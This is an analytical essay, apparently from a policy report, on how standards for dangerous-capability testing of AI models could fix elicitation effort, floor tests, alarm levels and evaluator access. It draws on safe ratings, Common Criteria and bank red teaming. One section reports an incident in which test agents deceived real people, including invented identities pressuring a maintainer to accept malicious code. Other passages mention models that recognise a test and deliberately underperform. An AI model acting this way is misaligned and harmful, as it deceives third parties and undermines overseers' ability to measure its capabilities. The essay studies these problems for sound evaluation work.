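The US government moved the other way. NIAP, the partnership that runs the American Common Criteria scheme, used to certify products at general assurance levels. Higher levels required more documentation and deeper analysis. But each vendor wrote its own list of security claims, and much of the testing depended on the laboratory's judgement, so two firewalls certified at the same level could have been examined rather differently. Evaluations were also slow and expensive. From about 2009, NIAP replaced the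 levels with protection profiles, each of which sets requirements and tests for one type of product. It wanted requirements that vendors could meet and that laboratories could test repeatably.

The new system made results easier to compare, but a laboratory that follows a profile has less reason to look for weaknesses that the profile's writers did not foresee. A vendor also gets little credit for making a product stronger than the profile requires. Both approaches survive in the current international standards, where ISO/IEC (2022) describes "attack-based" and "specification-based" evaluation as the two primary approaches.

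The American experience is a warning for AI, because prescribed tests suit a type of product whose weaknesses people already understand, and even then someone has to keep each profile up to date. Advanced AI models are in a sense one type of product, but their abilities change with each generation, so the profile's writers would have to foresee much more.

### Attacks on banks

European financial regulators fix the organisation and minimum length of an attack. In 2018, the European Central Bank introduced TIBER-EU, a framework for tests in which hired hackers imitate a bank's likely attackers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration tests of this kind, normally at least once every three years.

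Each test has a preparation phase, a testing phase and a closure phase. During testing, intelligence specialists first work out who might attack the firm and how. A red team then attacks the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend the systems do not. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the firm plans its repairs.

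If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access that it failed to obtain. This lets the red team test later stages of the attack instead of spending the remaining weeks on the stage that stopped it. AI testers do something similar when they give a model hints, as OpenAI did on its simulated networks. In both cases, the testers have to report where they gave help, because success after a leg-up is evidence only about the later stages.

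A second red team could follow the same phases for the same number of weeks, but nobody could expect it to get the same result, because the firm would have repaired the weaknesses the first team found and trained its staff. Authorities instead certify that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept it without ordering their own. They are recognising an adequate effort, which seems the right model for an open-ended search.

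### Describing the attacker in an AI test

The five Common Criteria factors carry over to dangerous-capability tests fairly well:

| Factor | In a dangerous-capability test |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Working days, and tokens for the model |
| Expertise | Skill in elicitation, and enough subject knowledge to recognise a useful answer |
| Knowledge of the target | Public documentation only, or also details of the model's training |
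| Window of opportunity | Attempts before the developer closes the account; unlimited if the weights are public |
| Equipment | Hardware, scaffolds, and data for further training |

UK AISI already thinks about attackers in similar terms. It notes that malicious actors vary in their technical ability to use elicitation methods, their expertise in writing prompts and assessing outputs, and their access to computing power.

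A standard could use these factors to describe a reference attacker. For example, it might require three specialists to work on a model for 20 days, with permission to train it further and a computing budget of $100,000. Two laboratories that met these terms would make a comparable effort even if they used different methods. The standard would also need rules on the testers' qualifications and their access to the model.

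Until someone measures how the factors trade off, reporting each one separately is more informative than combining them into one score. The Common Criteria points give the factors fixed relative weights, such as 8 points for a team of experts and 19 for more than six months' work. For AI, the relative weights are changing, because newer models gain more from extra tokens and depend less on a skilled scaffold-builder.

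Equal effort can still produce poor evidence if the testers work carelessly, and UK AISI's elicitation checklist is mainly meant to prevent this. Under the checklist, researchers choose a specific type of analysis and avoid data leakage, where information about the final test items influences the choice of method. Researchers also record their results in consistent formats, so that colleagues do not repeat failed approaches. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation would have, so a difference in elicitation between two laboratories could easily hide a difference between two models.

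### Separate items for tuning and for the final score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a more specific procedure for avoiding leakage. It recommends dividing the test items into three sets with no overlap:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, on which testers try things by hand and read the model's outputs;
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, on which they compare prompts, settings and other choices;
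- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they do not look at until they have finished tuning and which supplies the reported score.

Testers record each change and the settings they rejected, and label each run as debugging, development or final. The Network considers reusing items from tuning to calculate the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

The mistake matters because a setup can win by luck. Suppose testers try 20 setups on the same 50 tasks, and every setup has a true success rate of 40%. Each score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the expected excess of the best score over the true rate is

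expected excess = standard error × *c*

where *c* is the average value of the largest of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 setups *c* is about 1.87, so the winner will score about 53% on average. On new tasks it will fall back to 40%. With 5 setups the winner would score about 48%, and with 100 about 57%. In practice the errors are partly shared, because a lucky choice of tasks raises every setup's score, so the inflation would be somewhat smaller.

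Setups usually do differ in their true rates. Suppose these rates average 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of about √(5² + 7²), or 8.6 points, and the best of 20 will score about 56%. Only about a third of the variation in scores comes from real differences between setups, since 5² / (5² + 7²) is about 0.34. The winner's true rate is therefore about 45%, which is about 5 points above average, although its observed score is 16 points above.

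Rerunning the winning prompt on the same tasks corrects for lucky attempts, but only new tasks can show whether the testers fitted the prompt to the original ones. For example, a hint about an unusual file format will help every time the model processes that file, but perhaps on no other task.

The problem grows with the testers' effort. A standard that requires 20 days of elicitation will lead testers to try more setups than one that requires a single day, so it has a greater need for a separate evaluation set. That set can also stop being separate over time. If testers use the final results for one model to choose setups for the next, they are tuning on the evaluation items.

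Splitting the items makes the final score less precise. A quarter of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks is about 18. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error would be about 12 points on 18 tasks, compared with 6 on all 71. The Network accepts that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. A cyber range such as The Last Ones is a single item, so it cannot be split. Testers could tune their methods on other ranges and keep one for the final test, but few ranges exist.

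The rule also matters less for worst-case testing than for ordinary benchmarks. Suppose a model breaks into a network during tuning, with a prompt that works on no other network. The success rate on the tuning tasks is a poor measure of the model's general ability, but the break-in happened and another team can replay it. An attacker who cares about one target would also tune the method to that target. A standard should therefore require testers to take success rates from the evaluation set and to report dangerous successes from any set.

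The Network's glossary also recommends preregistration, in which testers document and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. A laboratory that fixes the attacker's effort could preregister the budget, the split of the items and the stopping rule, and still leave the method open.

### When testers may stop

Under EN 1143-1, testers continue a tool attack until they can no longer reasonably expect it to add information they need for the grade. This can happen when the attack's score exceeds that of an earlier attack, because the new attack can no longer have the lowest score. The testers can then stop without opening the safe a second time.

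AI testers have no equally clear point at which to stop, because a failed attempt doesn't show how much effort success would take. The "minimum informative budget" that AISI is working on depends on whether a model's "reach", meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, is still rising with more computation. AISI separates reach from reliability, or how consistently the model succeeds, and from efficiency, or how few tokens it needs. Reach is more relevant than the average score to whether a larger budget would reveal a new danger, because the average could keep rising only through better reliability on easy tasks. AISI plans to report reach and reliability against the budget, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that ended too soon.

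A rule based on reach can stop a test too early. Suppose three hard tasks remain, and doubling the budget would give the model a 30% chance of solving each one. The model would solve none of them 34% of the time, and the testers would then wrongly conclude that its reach had stopped rising. They could reduce this risk by giving the model several attempts at each task and stopping only after two doublings in a row without progress. Reach also stops rising when a model has solved the hardest task in the suite, so the rule works only if the suite contains tasks that the model still fails.

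The rule applies to computation but not to ideas, because a different scaffold might still do better. A sensible standard would therefore require testers to use all the working time allowed to the reference attacker, but let them stop adding tokens to a method once its performance levels off. They should set these terms before the test starts, because a developer that can stop whenever it likes could end the search while the results are still reassuring.

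### How long the result lasts

A safe's rating becomes less accurate when someone invents a better drill, even though the safe itself is no weaker. Blaze therefore denies that safe ratings are true lower bounds on the time a burglar needs, since later tools might be much faster. The same is true of a released model, whose weights stay fixed while methods for eliciting its abilities improve. Safes and models differ in how quickly these methods improve and how easily they spread.

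Physical security technology is fairly stable, and EN 1143-1 went seven years between its 2012 and 2019 editions. The contents list in iTeh's *Secure storage units* (2019) includes an optional designation, T2, that the earlier edition lacked. GlobalSpec's catalogue still lists the 2011 edition of UL 687 as active. A dangerous-capability standard revised as rarely would have missed the scaffold that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on memory errors, and every large increase in useful token budgets since.

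Burglars with a new drill also have to visit each safe and risk being heard, while someone who publishes a better scaffold improves results for everyone who has a copy of the model. GlobalPlatform raises a similar concern about connected devices. It considers attacks "catastrophic" if they scale, and it considers remote attacks far more interesting than physical ones. Manufacturers regularly patch many of those devices, and a developer can update a model it hosts, but it can't patch copies of an open-weight model that attackers have already downloaded.

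Choosing the budget is also easier for people who test safes. A time rating assumes that the safe is connected to an alarm, as ESSA explains, and the customer picks a rating long enough for help to arrive. A thirty-minute limit is therefore meaningful even if the burglar is willing to work all night. The developer of a hosted model can similarly interrupt an attacker by detecting misuse and closing the account. But nothing interrupts an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers, so the budget for testing such a model has to depend on what an attacker would be willing to spend, which is much harder to estimate.

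Safe tests also tend to understate how long a real burglar would need, which leaves some room for burglars to improve. According to ESSA, laboratories usually work several times faster than real burglars because they test regularly, study the drawings and get several tries. Blaze notes that opening a government container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may take an hour or longer in the field. AI testers could build in a similar margin by spending more than the reference attacker can afford today. If token prices halve every year and the result has to last two years, they would need four times the attacker's present token budget.

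That calculation allows for cheaper computation but not for new methods, and nobody can predict how much those will add. An effort-based result should therefore include its date, a list of the methods the testers tried and when it expires. The developer of a hosted model can repeat the search when the result expires or a much better method appears, and strengthen the safeguards if the new result is worse.

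## A standardised floor test: what each result shows

A floor test is a fixed, repeatable test that every covered model must take, and its score is a lower bound on what the model can do. When testers search freely within a set amount of effort, different laboratories may find different things. Using a floor test means giving up that search, but any competent laboratory can reproduce the score.

A standard for a floor test has to fix five parts. AISI's capture-the-flag suite can serve as an example, although the alarm level here is invented:

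| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The same 71 capture-the-flag tasks for every model |
| Scaffold | A command line and Python, with one set of prompts |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per attempt and five attempts per task |
| Scoring | The average share of attempts that produce the flag |
| Alarm level | 40%; a model that scores this or more trips the test |

The standard must also specify which version of the model the laboratory tests. If a developer may submit the version with its safeguards on, the score will partly measure how well the model refuses.

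The tasks, scaffold, budget and scoring produce a number, and testers can choose them mostly on technical grounds. The alarm level, which turns that number into a decision, depends on how much risk a government will accept and on what happens to a model that reaches it.

### Ability and danger

A model that reaches the test's threshold can do the test tasks. Weak elicitation doesn't undermine this result, because better elicitation could only have raised the score. The laboratory still has to rule out cheating and leaked answers, which can produce a high score without the ability.

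A model that stays below the alarm level has only failed to reach it with one scaffold and one budget, which may be weak evidence that it lacks the capability. For example, on the memory-error tests in CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo would have stayed far below an alarm level of 40% until testers gave it Project Naptime's scaffold.

A model can also do the tasks without being dangerous. One that can finish The Last Ones might still fail to break into a bank whose staff watch the network. Or its ability may add little to the danger because attackers can already download a model that is just as good. In both cases the score is correct but the alarm is false. The suite can also miss dangers that its tasks don't cover. A model that is poor at hacking would stay below the alarm level even if it could help someone make a pathogen.

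### How often the result misleads

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous, in the sense that a reference attacker could use them to cause severe harm. The test trips for 60% of the dangerous models and 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Trips | Stays below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not dangerous | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

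Before the test, the probability that a model is dangerous is 10%. If the model trips, that probability rises almost sixfold, to 60/105, or about 57%. If it stays below, the probability falls by only a little more than half, to 40/895, or about 4.5%. A regulator that banned all 105 models that tripped would ban 45 harmless ones.

The 4.5% figure is low mainly because dangerous models are rare in the example. The test still misses 40 of the 100 dangerous models. If half of all new models were dangerous, a model that scored below the alarm level on the same test would have a 30% chance of being dangerous. The share of new models that are dangerous probably rises as models improve, so the same low score should reassure a regulator less each year.

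The test may also get worse at detecting dangerous models, because AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from large token budgets. If only 30% of dangerous models reached the alarm level, the chance that a model below it was dangerous would rise from 4.5% to 7.6%, even if the share of models that are dangerous stayed at 10%.

These rates are all invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for a real dangerous-capability test. Measuring the 60% would require a group of models that thorough elicitation had already shown to be dangerous.

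### Lowering the alarm level

A regulator can lower the alarm level to allow for what the test misses. How much this helps depends on how far the scores of dangerous and harmless models overlap. Suppose the dangerous models' scores follow a bell curve around 42.5% and the other models' scores follow one around 23.5%, both with a standard deviation of 10 points. An alarm level of 40% then gives the rates used above, and lower levels give these:

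| Alarm level | Dangerous models that trip | Other models that trip | Chance of danger if below | Chance of danger if tripped | Trips per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 5% | 4.5% | 57% | 105 |
| 30% | 89% | 26% | 1.6% | 28% | about 320 |
| 20% | 99% | 64% | 0.4% | 15% | about 670 |

As the alarm level is lowered to widen the margin, each extra dangerous model caught comes with more false alarms. Lowering the level from 40% to 30% catches about 30 more dangerous models and adds nearly 190 false alarms, or about six per model. Lowering it again to 20% catches about nine more and adds about 340 false alarms, or roughly 36 per model.

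Whether six false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm leads to a few weeks of closer testing, six unnecessary investigations are probably worth it to find one dangerous model. If it blocks the release, false alarms do much more harm, and developers would lobby for a higher alarm level. A low alarm level therefore works best when the first consequence is mild.

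Testers can also build in a margin by choosing easier tasks. A model that cannot do a simple step of an attack cannot do the whole attack, provided that the step is necessary and the elicitation was good enough for that step. Adequate elicitation is easier to achieve for a simple step than for the full attack, because there is less for a clever scaffold to add.

### What the test is good for

The most obvious use is screening. Running AISI's tasks on one model costs only a few thousand dollars, so a laboratory could test every new model and important update.

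The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already uses light tests in this way. Under Measure 1.2, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. They choose and must justify the trigger points, which might depend on time, training computation or who has access to the model. These evaluations need not follow the code's detailed rules on rigour and elicitation. If the results warrant it, the developer examines the model more broadly or deeply, or carries out a full risk assessment. A low score does not excuse the developer from the full assessment due before release, so the light test can do little harm here.

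Evaluators can also use a floor test to compare models from different years, which they cannot do with an expert search because the experts and their methods change. The trend in scores applies only to the fixed test conditions, so a government should track it at more than one token budget.

A floor test would make it harder for developers to hide that they barely test their models. If a company reports that its model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outside laboratory gets 40% with a plain scaffold, the company's elicitation was poor. The regulator then has reason to doubt the company's other negative results. This may be the most useful function of a floor test, because it requires no assumption about how the score relates to real danger.

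The test also gives companies legal certainty, because they can run it before release and know roughly how the regulator's result will turn out. How well this works depends on reproducibility. If a model's true score on a 100-task test is 35% and the alarm level is 40%, random error alone would trigger the alarm about 15% of the time. If results also vary between laboratories with a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance rises to about 30%, and the company's legal position would partly depend on which laboratory it hired.

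The standard also needs a rule about repeat runs. With a random error of 5 points, a model whose true score is 42% has about a one-in-three chance of scoring below 40%. A developer that could run the test three times and submit the lowest score would get a result below 40% about 72% of the time. Registering each run in advance and averaging all of them would prevent this.

### Objections to a floor test

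One objection is that the best models soon solve nearly everything in the test, so they all trip the alarm. If 99% of dangerous models and 95% of the rest trip it, a trip raises the probability that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 10.4%. The regulator can then no longer use the test to decide which leading model needs the most attention. The test still has some use for models further behind, and a developer whose model stays below the alarm level would have unusually good evidence that it is not dangerous. The remedy is to add harder tasks and set a new alarm level on them, while keeping some old tasks to track the trend. This fix can be short-lived, since the newest models AISI tried already solve Zero Energy, its hardest range.

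Developers may also train their models to do badly on the test. Hidden tasks make this harder, and comparing scores on public and hidden tasks can reveal it. Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 public tasks and 35 of 100 hidden tasks of the same kind and difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be chance. Testers with permission to train the model further can also train it on a few similar tasks and retest it. A large jump in its score after so little training suggests that the model already had the ability.

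People worry most that the minimum will become all anyone does. The American experience with prescribed firewall tests gives this fear some support. For a developer that would otherwise test almost nothing, a required minimum is still an improvement. For developers that already do more, the effect depends on whether the law lets them skip other work after a low score. If it doesn't, they keep their other duties. If it does, the floor test starts to replace the work that would have revealed its mistakes.

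### An exemption in the EU's code of practice

The EU's code offers developers an exemption of this kind. Appendix 3.5 requires independent outside evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own tests. The developer may skip the outside evaluation of a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. (It may also skip it if a proper search turns up no qualified evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.)

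Appendix 2.2 sets three conditions for a similarly safe model:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" that are at least state-of-the-art. The developer may disregard negligible errors and minor gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
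3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in architecture, capabilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The developer makes this assessment itself and must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. Under the code, a developer that built the reference model is presumed to have this knowledge. The reference model must also have either completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. An older model can qualify even if nobody assessed it under the code, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

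The exemption has a sensible purpose, since qualified outside evaluators are scarce and many releases are smaller or slightly changed versions of existing models. If a developer shrinks a model that experts have already examined, and the result does worse on every relevant benchmark, another outside evaluation would probably find little.

The comparison is unreliable if a larger token budget helps one model more than the other. Suppose that with 2 million tokens per attempt, the reference model scores 30% and the new model scores 28%, so the new model meets the benchmark condition. Suppose also that each doubling of the budget adds 2 points to the reference model's score and 5 points to the new model's. The new model is ahead after one doubling, and after five, at 64 million tokens, it scores 53% and the reference model 40%. An attacker who can afford the larger budget would find the new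 model considerably more useful, although outside evaluators never had to examine it.

Real models can cross over in this way, as the original and retrained versions of the small model in *Budget Internalization* did. A light benchmark at the smaller budget would have ranked the original as weaker.

The code's other conditions help only partly. A steeper rise in score with more tokens is arguably a difference in capabilities, so a developer that knew about it could not claim the exemption. But the condition covers only known differences, and a developer that has run only the light benchmark would not know about this one. The safety margin could also help, but in the example the new model would have to score 15 points below the reference at 2 million tokens to be no better at 64 million. A developer can work out that figure only by running the larger test.

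The code may contain a better answer. Appendix 2.2 requires developers to run the benchmarks in accordance with Measure 3.2, and Appendix 3 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation for evaluations under that measure. On a strict reading, a developer would have to elicit both models to that standard before comparing them. But a benchmark run with that much effort is hardly light-weight, so developers may well read the rule more loosely.

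The AI Office could close most of the gap cheaply by asking for the comparison at two budgets, one light and one close to what the reference attacker could afford. The exemption would apply only if the new model scored no higher at either budget and its score was not rising faster at the larger one. The two-budget comparison would cost a few thousand dollars per model for hacking tasks. It would not account for differences in how the models respond to a new scaffold or further training, so the developer would still need some margin.

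The code is better read as not allowing an exempted model to serve as the reference for the next one, because it treats exempted models as having parts of the full assessment still to complete. If this were allowed, ten successive increases of 2 points could add up to 20 points without any outside evaluation. If a reference model later loses its status as safe, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped. The newer model can apparently stay on sale during that time.

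### Hidden data at NIST

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, AITE, shows how a public body can keep test material secret and still publish the results. In a road map dated July 24, NIST (2026) describes AITE as a neutral third party that tests AI models on unreleased data. Organisations that own such data submit a dataset and a task, developers volunteer models, and NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring. NIST plans a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, task, metric, score and uncertainty.

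The programme is small and does not test for dangerous capabilities. It began with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, but warns against expecting results on the present few to carry over to new data and tasks. The same warning would apply to a floor test with a few dozen hacking tasks.

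To become a floor test, AITE would need an alarm level, compulsory participation and rules on elicitation. Any test based on classified knowledge of weapons would have to run elsewhere, because NIST intends to handle data that is controlled but unclassified.

### The White House's hacking tests

The US government's other programme covers the right subject but discloses far less. The classified benchmark in the June 2026 executive order is in effect a voluntary floor test, and the threshold for a "covered frontier model" is its alarm level. Reaching that level has fairly mild consequences on paper. Under the order, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. The order also says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

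The administration finalised the tests at the start of August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report the results. Two days later, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the plan would not cover cheaper open models. A floor test costs so little that there is not much reason to exempt models whose weights cannot be withdrawn once released, even though cheaper models may be less capable on average.

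In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the text at the start of that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement struck in September. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, examined the government's list of withheld records, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 and 28 letters and emails to AI companies about trusted partners. The government argued that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

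The two American programmes differ most in what outsiders can learn:

| | NIST's AITE | White House hacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Quantum dots, genomics, video events at first | Hacking |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Test material | Hidden | Classified |
| Scoring | Published with the results | Not disclosed |
| Alarm level | None | Set by the NSA's director, not disclosed |
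| Results | Public, with uncertainty | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |

### Public and secret tests

Public tests let outsiders find mistakes. A fault like the wrong file name in the joint exercise on agents could last for years in a classified test, because few people would see it. Without the scoring rule and alarm level, outsiders also cannot estimate how many dangerous models the White House test misses or how many harmless ones it flags. IAPS, a think tank, points out that the order does not specify what will determine the threshold.

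Secrecy can also be unfair. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had shown it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the rules can prepare for them. Writing for the group that is suing, Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, adds that secret rules make it hard to tell whether officials are favouring some companies. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, AISI could not repeat an American test on the same model.

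The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks, because developers could train on published ones. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish, such as those containing unpatched weaknesses in real software or the steps for making a pathogen. The case for hiding the alarm level is weaker. A developer that knows the level is 40% may adjust its model until it scores 39%. But if the level is secret, developers cannot plan for the rule, and the test loses most of its value for legal certainty.

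Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for a public set of tests alongside the classified one. Taylor wants CAISI to start with biodefence, child safety and the labelling of synthetic material. Federal agencies could then require suppliers to show what they had checked, how, and with what uncertainty. One objection is that publishing the tests shows adversaries what to evade. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public and that people trust them for that reason.

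The comparison with cryptography supports only part of this. Publishing a good encryption algorithm doesn't weaken it, because its security depends on a secret key, but a test task becomes less useful once developers can train on it. The tasks are therefore more like the key, and the scaffold, budget, scoring rule and alarm level are more like the algorithm. On this view, whoever maintains the standard should publish the whole procedure with a few sample tasks, keep the live tasks hidden, and release old tasks when replacing them so that outsiders can look for faults.

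Independent assessors can check a test even when its procedure must stay classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model, but the assessors could examine the tasks, the scoring and the alarm level before any model arrives.

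## Expert probing: what can be required of open-ended work

Expert probing is open-ended testing in which specialists choose and change their methods as they learn about the model. If a model nearly breaks into a simulated network but keeps misreading one file, a floor test would only record the failure, while an expert can work out why it happened, give the model a better tool and see how much further it gets.

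Running a benchmark for longer is not expert probing, because the tasks, tools and prompts stay the same and nobody acts on the results of earlier attempts. A laboratory may well discover new abilities this way, for example by raising the token budget on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks from 50 million to 500 million.

Expert probing also differs from testing safeguards, although the same people often do both. Safeguard testers try to get past a model's refusals and filters to learn what a member of the public could obtain. In expert probing, those protections are off from the start, and testers look for the most the model can do. A safeguard tester might get past every filter and receive instructions that don't work, or might never get past the filters of a model that has a dangerous ability, which matters a great deal if someone steals the model.

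### What experts can add to a score

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test whose score would not have shown the most important result. In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on them, with 122 runs in all. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters. The fixed test measured how well each agent solved a security challenge.

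On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers, and the institute stopped every run within about an hour. Over the following days it reviewed all 122 runs, using automated scans of the transcripts and manual analysis by experts. In 10 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

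A table of scores for the two ranges would have shown none of this, because the challenge did not test whether a model would deceive real people to finish a task. A simple count of runs would also have misled readers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of the 43 it made (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other, out of 35 (3%). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Someone had to read the transcripts to discover this and to see that most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort.

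The review also found a faulty prompt that had led some agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. Others misbehaved even with the correct instructions. Nobody had planned any of this as expert probing. A planned probe would have gone further, for instance by varying the instructions to see when the behaviour stopped.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, is a more ordinary case. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test it. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo was concerned that it might have recognised that it was being tested. Apollo was testing how the model tends to behave, but the same doubt affects capability tests, since a model that recognises one could deliberately do badly.

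### Requirements that leave the method open

If a standard told experts which methods to use, their work would become another fixed test. It can, however, specify who does the work and what they have to work with. Appendix 3.4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does this for developers' own testing teams, and Appendix 3.5 extends the same terms to outside evaluators. With the code's rules on independence and records, the requirements are:

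| Subject | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Qualifications | A team with both technical skill and knowledge of the risk; indicators include a PhD or equivalent experience, a published test method of one's own, or three years' relevant work |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods |
| Computing budget | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, with engineers to fix bugs or refusals that lower the results |
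| Model access | The version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's reasoning and internal workings |
| Information | The system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate |
| Independence | For outside evaluators, no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer |
| Record | A detailed description of the tests, results and strategies, which the developer keeps for at least 10 years |

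An auditor could check most of the team's qualifications on paper, but they are a weak guide to skill in elicitation. A virologist with a PhD, for example, may never have built a scaffold. A more informative test would be to give the team a model with a hard-to-find ability that others have already confirmed, and see whether the team can find it.

The code gives 20 business days as an indication, which leaves room for exceptions. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests. Preparation also takes up a larger share of a short test. Suppose a team needs three days to install its tools and get used to the model, which leaves two days for probing in a five-day test and 17 in a 20-day test. If each day of probing has an independent 2% chance of revealing a danger, the five-day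 team will find it about 4% of the time and the 20-day team about 29%, so a test four times as long is about seven times as likely to succeed.

Even 20 days may be much less than an attacker would spend. In its rules on preventing theft of models, the code describes outside attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Ten people would put in about 600 working days in three months, while three evaluators would put in 60 in 20 days. The code does not apply this description to its tests, and evaluators start with advantages that such attackers lack. But the comparison suggests that a standard should base the length of testing on the reference attacker's effort and treat 20 days as a minimum.

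The code calls only for an "adequate" computing budget. Since AISI found that raising the computing limit changes both measured capability and the apparent speed of progress, a standard should set an amount or at least require testers to state how much they used.

The rule on records is also a little vague. "Strategies" could include the approaches that failed, but a developer could easily describe only the one that worked best. A standard should require developers to describe the failed approaches as well as the best one.

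### Three levels of access

The code does not define "adequate" access to a model either. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels that developers, evaluators and regulators could refer to. Each level includes everything in the one before:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("black-box") | Send prompts and read outputs and reasoning, with filters off and a version that has no refusal training | The system prompt, the topics in the training data, and brief statements about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
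| AL2 ("grey-box") | Train it further on their own data, change how it samples text, and see the probabilities of its tokens | Detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 ("white-box") | Read and change its internal states, and train it toward any objective they define | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

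Seeing token probabilities can save an evaluator a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 replies. An evaluator who can only read outputs would need about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate from a single pass how likely that exact answer is. The method works for short, known answers but not for a long hacking task, where many sequences of commands could succeed.

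Deeper access may also make results depend less on who does the testing. An evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts someone might give a model, so a black-box result depends on the techniques the evaluator chooses. On models with public weights, researchers have used white-box methods to uncover harmful abilities that prompting missed. When the three levels appeared, no outside evaluator had tried such methods on a closed model.

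The proposal matches AL1 to what the code calls "best practice", AL2 to the "state of the art" and AL3 to more innovative methods. This is an interpretation of the code, based on what companies had disclosed about the access they gave. The proposal suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 for even larger jumps where the release depends on the results.

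For a worst-case claim, evaluators' access should depend more on what access an attacker would have than on the size of the jump. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further and examine its internal states, so evaluators with AL1 access would be simulating a weaker attacker than the real one. Developers object to AL3 mainly because of the risk of leaks, which matters little when they are about to publish the weights, so AL3 should be the normal level for open-weight releases. For a hosted model, AL2 would be a reasonable minimum wherever customers can train the model themselves.

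### Reporting what the testers did

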